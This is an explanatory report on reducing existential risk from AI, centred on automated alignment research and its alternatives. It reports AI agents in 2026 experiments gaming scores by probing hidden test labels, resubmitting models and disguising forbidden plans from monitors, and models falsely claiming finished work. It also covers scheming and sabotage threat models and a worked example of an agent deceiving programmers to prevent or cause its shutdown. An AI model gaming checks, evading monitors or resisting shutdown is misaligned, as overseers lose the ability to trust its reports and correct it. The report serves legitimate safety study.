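# Reducing Existential Risk from AI Without Relying on AI: The Strategies and How Credible Researchers Judge Them

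## The risk, the plan to let AI solve it, and the alternatives

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish it from catastrophic risk by whether recovery remains possible. In their classification, a catastrophe affects about a tenth of the world's population, and civilisation can rebuild afterwards. Civilisation cannot recover from an existential disaster, either because everyone is dead or because the survivors are permanently trapped, for example under a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove. Nobody can learn from such a mistake, so safeguards have to be in place before the danger arrives.

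Grey and Segerie trace the danger to people who misuse AI, to AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and to AI's slow effects on economies and institutions. Researchers call the second of these misalignment, and it is central to the dispute over whether AI should do its own safety research.

### Why powerful AI might be dangerous

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) reduce the argument to two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Developers have steadily improved AI by using more compute, the processing power that trains and runs it, which supports the first premise. So does the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their own more capable successors. That process could lead to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the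 best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Cappelen and colleagues do not think the danger depends on superintelligence, since millions of AIs of roughly human ability might be enough if they controlled much of the economy and weaponry.

The second premise does not require AI systems to be malicious. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so a capable system would have reason to gather power and resist control even if its goal had nothing to do with either. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. Companies also want AI workers that advance their interests against those of other firms, so training favours systems that compete with some humans.

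Critics reply that conflict between humans and AI need not end in destruction. Cappelen and colleagues answer that humanity may be unable to deter far more powerful AIs, and that even conflicts between nation states carry a serious risk of extinction over thousands of years. This answer depends on the long timescale, so it is weaker as a case for disaster within a few decades.

The disaster could also be gradual. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts an overt takeover with smaller harms that accumulate, eroding political and economic structures until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Making each AI system obey its owner would not by itself prevent such a collapse.

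Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Humanity could survive with less, since, as Cappelen and colleagues point out, an AI that cared only about obscure mathematics, or that left for space, would pose no threat. They doubt that such indifference would last, because a company whose AI left would build another that it could use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has written a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, sets a higher standard than survival. He defines "victory" as avoiding loss of control while still gaining the main benefits of superintelligence, and "costly non-failure" as keeping control by giving up some of those benefits.

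Success is hard to verify by either standard. In the best-known training method, people compare pairs of model outputs, and developers adjust the model towards the outputs those people prefer. A model could be rated highly this way while scheming, that is, strategically pursuing a hidden goal while appearing to comply. Many models can also recognise when they are being tested. This evaluation awareness makes their good behaviour in tests harder to interpret.

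### The plan: AI that aligns its successors

Several leading companies intend to build AI about as good as human researchers, and then have it do much of the work of aligning more powerful systems. In this approach, called automated alignment research, AI systems propose, run and partly judge the work. *Research acceleration* (2026) sets out OpenAI's timeline. In September the company announced that it had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028 it aims to have an automated AI researcher, which it expects could also work on alignment.

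The plan is attractive because AI could supply a lot of research labour, since software can run fast and in many copies. Carlsmith, who takes the risk seriously, argues that people should try as hard as they can to use future AI labour for safety. But the plan is partly circular, because developers would have to rely on a system's research before they had a dependable way to tell whether they could trust it. The skills needed for this research also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI has acknowledged it does not yet know how to get to full recursive self-improvement safely with aligned systems.

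Reliance on AI is a matter of degree. AI is a tool when it writes code that a researcher then checks, an assistant when it runs a whole experiment that a person has specified, and an author when it chooses the hypothesis and designs the experiment. Reliance is greatest when AI is also the judge and decides which results are sound, including results about whether its successor is safe. Errors and deception are most dangerous at that level because no human checks the AI's decisions.

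OpenAI's account of its own work puts the company around the assistant stage. Staff still choose the questions, decide which findings deserve more work, and have the final say on whether to enlarge, release or pause a system. A follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured where the company's agents fall short. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of finished models.

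AI models are weaker still at judgement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Alignment research consists largely of designing tests and weighing arguments, so the plan depends most on the skills where AI has the poorest record.

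### The alternatives, in two frameworks

In the alternatives, people still produce and judge the work, though most who pursue them use AI as a tool. Two frameworks help show the purpose of each alternative.

Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", each making one of their two premises false. Progress may stall because the science is too hard. Humanity may ban the research. Powerful AI may have goals that give it no reason to destroy humanity. Or people may oversee AI well enough to detect and disable any system that has such a reason.

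Each story has its own obstacle. The talent and money now going into AI make a stall less likely. A ban has to overcome a race in which anyone who stops lets rivals get ahead. Alignment has to overcome competition for resources and control. Oversight has to be almost perfect for a very long time, but human supervisors and shutdown switches sometimes fail. Cappelen and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the hope that AI will make AI safe. Even if safety usually stays ahead, some new capabilities will exceed the existing protections for a while, and enough of these periods add up to a high risk.

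Carlsmith begins from what a civilisation needs in order to keep its most powerful AI within the range it can handle safely. Safety progress widens that range. Risk evaluation tells developers where the range ends and how close they are to the edge, and capability restraint keeps them from crossing it. The main alternatives fit into these frameworks as follows:

- Alignment research led by people aims at safety progress, and so at the survival stories of alignment and oversight. Much of it is interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations to learn what it represents and why it acts, which also improves risk evaluation.
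- Safety by mathematical proof would rest on formal verification, a computer-checked proof that a system meets a stated specification. Carlsmith counts it as a possible milestone, but warns that too much attention to provable safety can starve humbler methods that work.
- Law and outside auditing can require developers to test their systems, disclose the results and answer for harm. They serve risk evaluation when auditors learn something new, and restraint when a regulator can stop a release.
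- Resilience is society's capacity to prevent, absorb and recover from harm once capable AI is in use. Carlsmith files it under safety progress, because a world that is harder to attack can live with more capable AI.
- Slowing or halting development is capability restraint in its purest form. Pacing deliberately slows the growth of capabilities. A pause or halt stops the training of more capable AI for a set time or until stated conditions are met, and a lasting halt would be the survival story of a ban.
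- Raising human ability, through biology, brain-computer interfaces or computer emulation of whole brains, would supply better researchers for all three of Carlsmith's factors. Its advocates expect enhanced people to keep human motives by default, which nobody can assume of an AI.

These strategies can conflict. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents are among the more likely routes to a ban, and they note that safety work that prevents a visible accident may also make a ban less likely. They conclude that some of the effort should go into using the accidents and near misses that do occur, not that people should let accidents happen.

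Their framework also yields a probability of disaster. Let *s* be the chance that a given layer of protection holds if all the earlier ones have failed. Humanity is destroyed only if all four layers fail, so the chance of destruction is (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)(1 − *s*₃)(1 − *s*₄). Cappelen and colleagues work through several imaginary observers:

| Observer | Progress stalls | Humanity bans it | AI is aligned | AI is overseen | Chance of destruction |
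|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

The inputs are only illustrative, but the arithmetic shows that a very low estimate requires great confidence in at least one layer or considerable confidence in several.

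### How much time there may be

METR tracks AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold each year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

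The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used evidence of this kind to predict when AI will reach particular capabilities. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would choose it without any humans over the world's best human team without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Three months earlier, even the group member who expected the fastest progress put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at only 50%.

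METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of the company that makes the Claude models, changed their minds most. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues derive from this a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Their own model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November, and they could not establish why it had underestimated the effect. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the forecast rests heavily on data that outsiders cannot check, although the group's various methods agree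 on a date between early 2027 and mid-2028.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) disputes the pace with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. Naam compares the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time in real work there with the length that benchmark scores predict for the same models. The predictions are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. He blames the benchmarks for favouring clear-cut tasks that a computer can mark.

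OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours supports the same conclusion. It suggests a 50% time horizon of a few hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. If performance on real work improved as quickly as benchmark scores, a tenfold gap would mean a delay of only about a year. Naam's more important claim is that real work improves more slowly. He says OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. Four months at one company is weak evidence of a trend, but it concerns the actual work that the forecasts are about.

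If the shorter forecasts are right, strategies that need a decade are of little use alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group, favours a halt. Carlsmith understands its leaders to want a global pause that would give time to develop enhanced human researchers.

### Two meanings of "credible"

A strategy can be credible in the sense that it would work if people carried it out, or in the sense that people will carry it out. A ban is more credible in the first sense than in the second. Cappelen and colleagues observe that a ban that held would avoid the difficulties of both alignment and oversight, because the dangerous systems would never exist. But they see much less reason to expect such a ban, given the disagreement about the danger, the profits at stake and the race between developers. Carlsmith adds that better technology for monitoring a pause may not help much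 if political will is the main thing missing.

By contrast, few people doubt that someone will try automated alignment research, because companies are already building the AI researchers and have announced dates for them. The doubt is whether the resulting research would be sound.

Single probabilities, like those in the table, hide this difference. Two researchers might both give a ban a one-in-ten chance of saving humanity, one because she expects secret projects to evade it and the other because he expects no government to sign. The first problem calls for better detection methods and the second for persuasion, which may change the odds he started from.

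## Experiments in which AI does the safety research, and the objections

OpenAI's Superalignment team set out to automate alignment research in 2023. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, argued that existing alignment methods depend on people supervising AI, and that people could not reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. They proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher." The team later collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* recounts, but Leike now leads alignment science at Anthropic, which published two trials of automated alignment research in 2026.

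Leike makes the case for the plan in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). Aligning a superintelligence might be extremely difficult, but he thinks people do not have to do it directly. They need a model as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned well enough that they trust it with that research more than they trust themselves. This is a much easier target, because the model works in their own field and they can read and understand its work. If people can work out how to align a superintelligence, a model of equal ability can too.

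Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), calls such a system an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), a term he takes from Leike. Building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so anyone who could build an aligned superintelligence unaided could also build an alignment MVP, and would then have far more labour for the remaining work. The argument does not cover the case where no amount of human-level research would be enough. Carlsmith accepts this, and says the remaining options would then be never to build superintelligence or to enhance human researchers.

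Leike is optimistic partly because Anthropic's models improved markedly on automated audits during 2025, often after quite simple changes to their training. In these audits, one AI tries to provoke bad behaviour from a model and another judges the transcript. He admits that his team made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks", where nobody can easily say what counts as a good answer, and that alignment research is such a task. He proposes making as much of this research measurable as possible, letting models try many ideas, and having them replicate the interesting results many times.

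Some researchers support the plan without sharing his optimism. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, doubts that anyone knows how to align superhuman AI, but he told Transformer that there are no better options if progress speeds up.

### April 2026: a weak teacher and a strong student

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave AI agents a problem that resembles people supervising a smarter AI. A small model labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. The agents had to find a training method that would make the larger model much better than its teacher. Their score was the "performance gap recovered":

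(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (student's accuracy if trained on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

A score of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a score of 1 means it does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. Their main task was to train a student model to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. They scored 0.97 after five days and 800 agent-hours, at a cost of about $18,000. Two of the human authors had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. The humans worked fewer hours and were not trying to invent new methods, so the difference reflects labour and freedom to explore as well as skill.

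Each agent began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion from the researchers. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and did much worse, though they still scored almost three times the human result. People might not have tried some of the agents' methods. One method, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the larger model already grouped the data internally.

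Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that, on other tasks, the best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the runner-up scored 0.75 in mathematics but made coding performance worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems, it produced no statistically significant improvement. Wen and colleagues suspect that they adapted the method poorly, but also observe that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models used to develop them.

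The agents also raised their scores by cheating. On the mathematics task, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it bypassed the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to find out which ones worked. Agents also uncovered hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each fix. Limiting submissions suppressed the cheating only when the limit was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours.

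Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but the agents could check their test score as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects tuning to that test. The results on new tasks are better evidence of what the methods can do.

### August 2026: ten known failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner studied ten faults that deployed models might plausibly show. For each fault, a team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. Each method the agents proposed trained a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. The agents could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or use test data, and an AI monitor checked their code before it ran.

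A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public tests. For each test it calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve any one of the tests scored zero. Chen and colleagues report these results for the best methods:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
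|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
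| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The improvements carried over to tests the agents had never seen and to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared in almost all the conversations run with Petri, an auditing tool in which an AI invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. However, the results did not generalise when agents optimised for a single test, so success depended partly on the range of tests that people had chosen.

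Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged general ability, but their check used too few test questions to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. All ten of the winning methods passed, even though their scores for following instructions fell, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them.

For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, taking up to eight hours each. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents' best methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the average proposal from six human researchers closed 20%. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one.

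The human researchers also could not test and revise their ideas, while each of the agents' results was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison mainly as support for dividing the work so that people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine the results. The agents did equally well whether or not they started from a human idea.

In a further trial that came closer to the plan itself, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5 and had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5's best data closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. However, Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same kind of audit, which covered only the ten failures. The researchers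 also did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

This time the monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most cases an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. Some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The monitors could catch this because Claude still tends to mention such intentions in its written reasoning, and Anthropic warns that future models may not. The agents, the code reviewer and the cheating monitor all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so all three could miss a fault that this model cannot recognise. Using teams of agents may add a separate risk, since Anthropic has also found that they produce more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

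### How honest research could produce a false all-clear

Cheating is not the only way for the plan to fail. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that AI researchers with no hidden goals could still convince a company that a dangerous successor is safe. The authors work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their argument runs as follows:

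1. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next system is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the company deploys that system, which then helps to assess its own successor.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because it would mean giving the system a real opportunity to do serious harm. Researchers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and studies of the model's internals, and then judge what the results imply. This judgement has no clear criteria, and people make it with systematic errors.
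3. Developers train AI researchers partly on human approval. Where human judgement is flawed, this training favours work that looks right, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss. AI systems can also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.
4. Someone has to combine many results into one estimate. The results may share assumptions, methods and an AI author, in which case they can all be wrong together. Treating them as independent makes the estimate far too confident, even if each result is correct within its stated uncertainty.
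5. Most sciences correct such errors by trying again. Physicists gave up the aether, the medium in which light waves supposedly travelled, after experiments and a better theory. In alignment, the first sign of an error could be the deployment of a dangerous system.

A small calculation shows how much the fourth step matters. Suppose a system has a flaw that each of ten checks has a 20% chance of missing. If the checks err independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a chance *b* that the flaw lies in a blind spot all ten share. To keep each check's overall miss rate at 20%, the miss rate outside the blind spot, *m*, must satisfy *b* + (1 − *b*)*m* = 0.2. The chance that all ten miss the flaw is then *b* + (1 − *b*)*m*¹⁰, which is almost exactly *b*.

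| Chance that the flaw is in a shared blind spot | Chance that all ten checks miss it | Chance that a system is flawed after passing all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00001% | 0.00001% |
| 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 20% | 20% | 17% |

The last column assumes that the system had a 50% chance of being flawed before the checks, and that a sound system always passes. Each check has the same error rate in every row, so testing the checks one at a time would not reveal a shared blind spot. Adding more checks with the same blind spot would not help either. With a 10% chance of a shared blind spot, a system that passed a hundred checks would still have a 9% chance of being flawed.

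Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example, in which ten research papers all depend on the same theory of why AI systems behave as they do. Basing the assessment on a few key papers would simplify the correlations, but if an AI picks the papers, people have to trust its choice.

A reader who replied to Leike's essay extends the point to whole fields. Science corrects itself because different groups of people make different mistakes, and it would lose much of that protection if one model, or a few closely related ones, did most of the research. The reader adds that even apparently mechanical tasks, such as deciding what to plot, involve small judgements, so nobody could check them all.

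Human researchers share biases too, so the question is whether automation makes the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models misreport their work. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. People can still catch many such errors fairly easily. The claim that errors by later models will be harder to find than human errors is a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing it directly by having one team use an AI to hide errors in a body of research and another team try to find them.

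### Delegating the checkable work first

Carlsmith had already offered a way to reduce this problem by sorting alignment research according to how people can judge it. Some research has a number to improve, as in both of Anthropic's studies. Other research resembles ordinary science, where experiments and mathematics expose mistakes even without a single score. Conceptual research, such as devising a safety strategy or an account of what agency is, has neither kind of check. People can judge it only by thinking and arguing, and they have a poor record of reaching agreement that way.

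He would hand over the experimental and formally checkable work first, then use large amounts of it to find better ways of judging the rest. Automated researchers could test methods of scalable oversight, in which AI helps people judge work they could not judge well alone. For example, these researchers could measure whether listening to two AIs debate a question leads people to the right answer, in a field where the right answers are known.

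Researchers could also study how an AI produces its research. People trust a colleague's work partly because they have reason to think the colleague is trying to do it well, and Carlsmith points out that evidence of this is harder to get for an AI. Interpretability and behavioural experiments might supply it by showing whether a model that works honestly on tasks people can check also does so on tasks they can't.

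This may sound circular, since the alignment MVP would itself have to be good at conceptual research. Carlsmith replies that people might build an AI physicist without doing much new physics themselves. He is "cautiously optimistic" that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances that experiments can't check.

The Anthropic studies support the first half of his proposal, because the agents improved measurable scores. Neither study tested whether such work makes conceptual research easier to judge. Anthropic hopes that better ways for weak models to supervise strong ones will eventually help train agents on vaguer tasks, but the failure to improve Sonnet 4 leaves that hope untested.

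Carlsmith also concedes that the safety case for an alignment MVP is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into a judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think the plan is likely to go wrong at this step. They doubt that present forms of scalable oversight can help, because these methods break a question into parts and assume that the answers are easy to recombine, which is not true of correlated probabilities. The two sides disagree about whether people can make this judgement well enough with the help they are likely to have.

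The reply is weaker if the AIs doing the research are scheming, because they could sabotage it or hold back their best ideas. Anthropic says developers would then have to either forgo much of the benefit of their best tools or trust them and miss the sabotage. Carlsmith would try to prevent or detect scheming, and sees getting useful research from systems known to be scheming as a frightening last resort. In the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* he also accepts that research into AI capabilities may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. If so, automation could widen the gap between the two, which is one reason he wants limits on capability development.

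In *Automation collapse* (2024), Irving, Korbak and Hilton question how much safety comes from testing AI research by experiment. Irving also co-wrote the May 2026 paper. Suppose an AI invents a new way to train safe systems, and people accept it because the systems it produces pass their tests. To trust the AI's method as much as a well-understood human one, people could study it until they understand why it works. But then they have to judge the AI's reasoning, the difficulty that testing was meant to avoid.

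Alternatively, they could show that the AI researcher, its working environment and the tests would together catch any unsafe result. In that case, people have designed a safety method themselves and left the AI to fill in the details. The supposedly automated scheme has "collapsed" into a human-designed one and needs the same safety case as any other.

Irving and colleagues still think automation could be useful, since the resulting scheme might be much faster. They want developers to write the safety case before they begin, and to ask whether a less automated version would be enough. That version could use weaker models, which are less likely to be misaligned, and would be easier to analyse and secure.

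The August study is an example of such a human-designed scheme. People chose the tests, hid some of them from the agents and set the rules for the monitors. Agents also had to describe each method in a short paper before seeing any results, so that people could follow what they had done. In April, Wen and colleagues found the agents' methods much quicker to check than to invent. They expect that to change if developers reward agents only for results, because the agents may then produce ideas that nobody can easily verify.

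### Systems more capable than their judges

In the April experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, but the experimenters had the correct answers, which let them calculate a score of 0.97 and tell a real improvement from a trick. Nobody will have the correct answers for the hardest work of a system more capable than every human expert.

The larger models in the August study do not fill this gap. The biggest open model had 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, but all the open models were weaker than the Claude agents that worked on them. Only the trial with Opus 4.8 involved a system more capable than the one aligning it, by two points on a general capability index (158 against 156).

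A small difference does suit the plan, in which each generation of models aligns a slightly stronger one. But the plan needs many such steps to succeed in a row. If each step independently had a 95% chance of success, ten in a row would have about a 60% chance. The real chance at each step is unknown, and it may fall as the work becomes harder for people to follow. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read what their models produce. The audited models' ability to recognize when they are being evaluated adds to the difficulty.

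There is also no agreed standard for when a model is ready to do this research. The alignment researchers Transformer asked knew of no public test for whether a model is aligned well enough to do safety research independently.

Better experiments are possible. Bowkis and colleagues suggest asking non-experts to judge work that takes expertise to judge, and measuring how much an oversight method improves their verdicts. Researchers could also use finished projects whose results are too recent to be in the model's training data. Either design would show how well people can supervise work beyond their own ability, but only up to the level of the experts who supply the correct answers. Above that level, developers would have to extrapolate from these results or find a guarantee that doesn't depend on anyone being able to judge the work.

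## Theory and proof: making safety a mathematical result

Mathematics offers a guarantee of this kind, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Some researchers want to understand goals and agency mathematically before anyone builds a powerful system. Others accept that companies will build systems nobody fully understands, and would let those systems act only where a proof or a calculated bound shows that the risk is small.

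### Agent foundations and the shutdown problem

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of goals, agency and rational choice, and of how a very capable system with goals would behave. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) led this work in the 2010s. One main subject of the work was corrigibility, a system's readiness to let its makers correct it or switch it off.

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) attribute a system's lack of corrigibility to instrumental convergence, which gives the system reason to protect even a mistaken goal. In their view, developers who cannot make a system corrigible have a good enough reason to abandon the project.

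They first reject two obvious remedies. One is to leave the AI uncertain about its goal so that it learns from people. But an AI that had to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. The other is to penalise deception, which would give the AI a reason to search for ways of misleading people that the definition of deception doesn't cover.

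Soares and colleagues then turn to a small model. An agent acts once, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent maximises a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. The programmers have one function for the agent's ordinary work, *U*ₙ, and another that rewards shutting down, *U*ₛ. They need to combine these so that the agent:

1. shuts down when they press the button;
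2. has no reason to prevent them from pressing it;
3. has no reason to make them press it;
4. builds only successors and subsystems that also obey the button;
5. otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

The simplest combination uses the ordinary score if nobody presses the button and a fixed payoff for shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty lies in choosing the payoff. Suppose that normal running is worth 10 points and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. By deceiving them, the agent can lower this chance to 10% or raise it to 90%, but the effort costs it one point if it goes on running. Its expected scores are then:

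| Payoff for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 | Prevent it |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | Leave it alone |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 | Cause it |

If the payoff is high, an agent that could not reach the button might deliberately cause harm to make people press it. In this example, the agent leaves the button alone only if the payoff is between 7.75 and 10.25. If deception loses the agent 0.1 points instead of one, the range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. An agent that is better at deceiving people therefore needs a more exact payoff. The right payoff also changes as the agent works, since an agent that wins a lottery has more to lose from shutdown than it did before.

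Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had suggested making the AI indifferent to whether anyone stops it. Soares and colleagues test a version in which the payoff adjusts itself. After a first action *a*, the agent's score in the shutdown case is *U*ₛ + *f*(*a*), where

*f*(*a*) = E[*U*ₙ | button not pressed, *a*] − E[*U*ₛ | button pressed, *a*]

and E stands for the expected value. The adjustment makes both cases worth the same on average, so the agent will not pay anything to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when told to. But it now chooses its first action as if it were certain that nobody will press the button, and this has two bad consequences.

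Suppose the agent writes software for heavy building machinery. It will not make the machines obey the shutdown button if doing so takes any effort. *U*ₛ may include a huge penalty for machines that keep running after a shutdown, but the adjustment fully offsets it.

The adjustment can also give the agent a reason to control when its shutdown button is pressed. Suppose the ordinary goal is worth 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so that just watching the coin is worth 5 points on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the unpressed case would be worth 10 points, and the adjustment would raise the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm has no effect on the coin. When more is at stake, such an agent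 might arrange its own shutdown after every bad outcome, or stop people from shutting it down after a good one.

Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might solve the coin problem. They consider the machinery problem harder, because an agent that behaves as if it had only its ordinary goal until someone presses the button has no reason to use resources to keep the button working.

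These results rule out some natural designs, but they don't prove that corrigibility is impossible. They also concern agents with an explicit utility function, which developers do not write for today's language models. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it escaped control, it would switch itself off, which would also alert its developers to a dangerous ability. This goal could give the AI a reason to attempt the manipulation described in the bottom row of the table, but Goldstein argues that the problem is less serious than Soares and colleagues believed.

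### Why MIRI turned to policy, and who continues

MIRI changed its strategy mainly because it thought time was running out. In January 2024 its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, said that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction, so MIRI would prioritize policy and public communication. It now proposes an international treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

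Vanessa Kosoy is among those who have continued working on the theory. In *AI Alignment Metastrategy* (2023) she proposes stopping as much work on AI capabilities as possible while researchers develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. They would then test the theory in experiments designed to do little damage if it is wrong, and move to more ambitious tests only if it passes.

She argues for putting theory first partly by asking how anyone could know that companies' behavioural tests and interpretability tools work if there is no theory to check them against. She also thinks trial and error tends to produce the most dangerous kind of knowledge, namely designs that work well for reasons nobody understands and that less careful developers can copy.

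Kosoy admits that the theory has "a long way to go", and that someone else may build a dangerous system first. One commenter doubts that mathematics can lead all the way from atoms to human values, and thinks psychology and machine learning are more useful. Kosoy answers such doubts by arguing that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt at the theory before trying anything else. That is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't tell us how long it will take. If the forecasts that superhuman AI researchers will arrive in 2027 are roughly right, her strategy depends on someone else slowing AI development.

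### A guarantee in three parts

Engineers can sometimes guarantee that a system is safe without a general theory of agency. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want developers of dangerous AI to meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear power stations. They note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better engineering theory later cut the rate to below 0.4% per decade. Testing alone cannot give this assurance for AI, because testers may miss a failure and a deceptive system may recognise the test.

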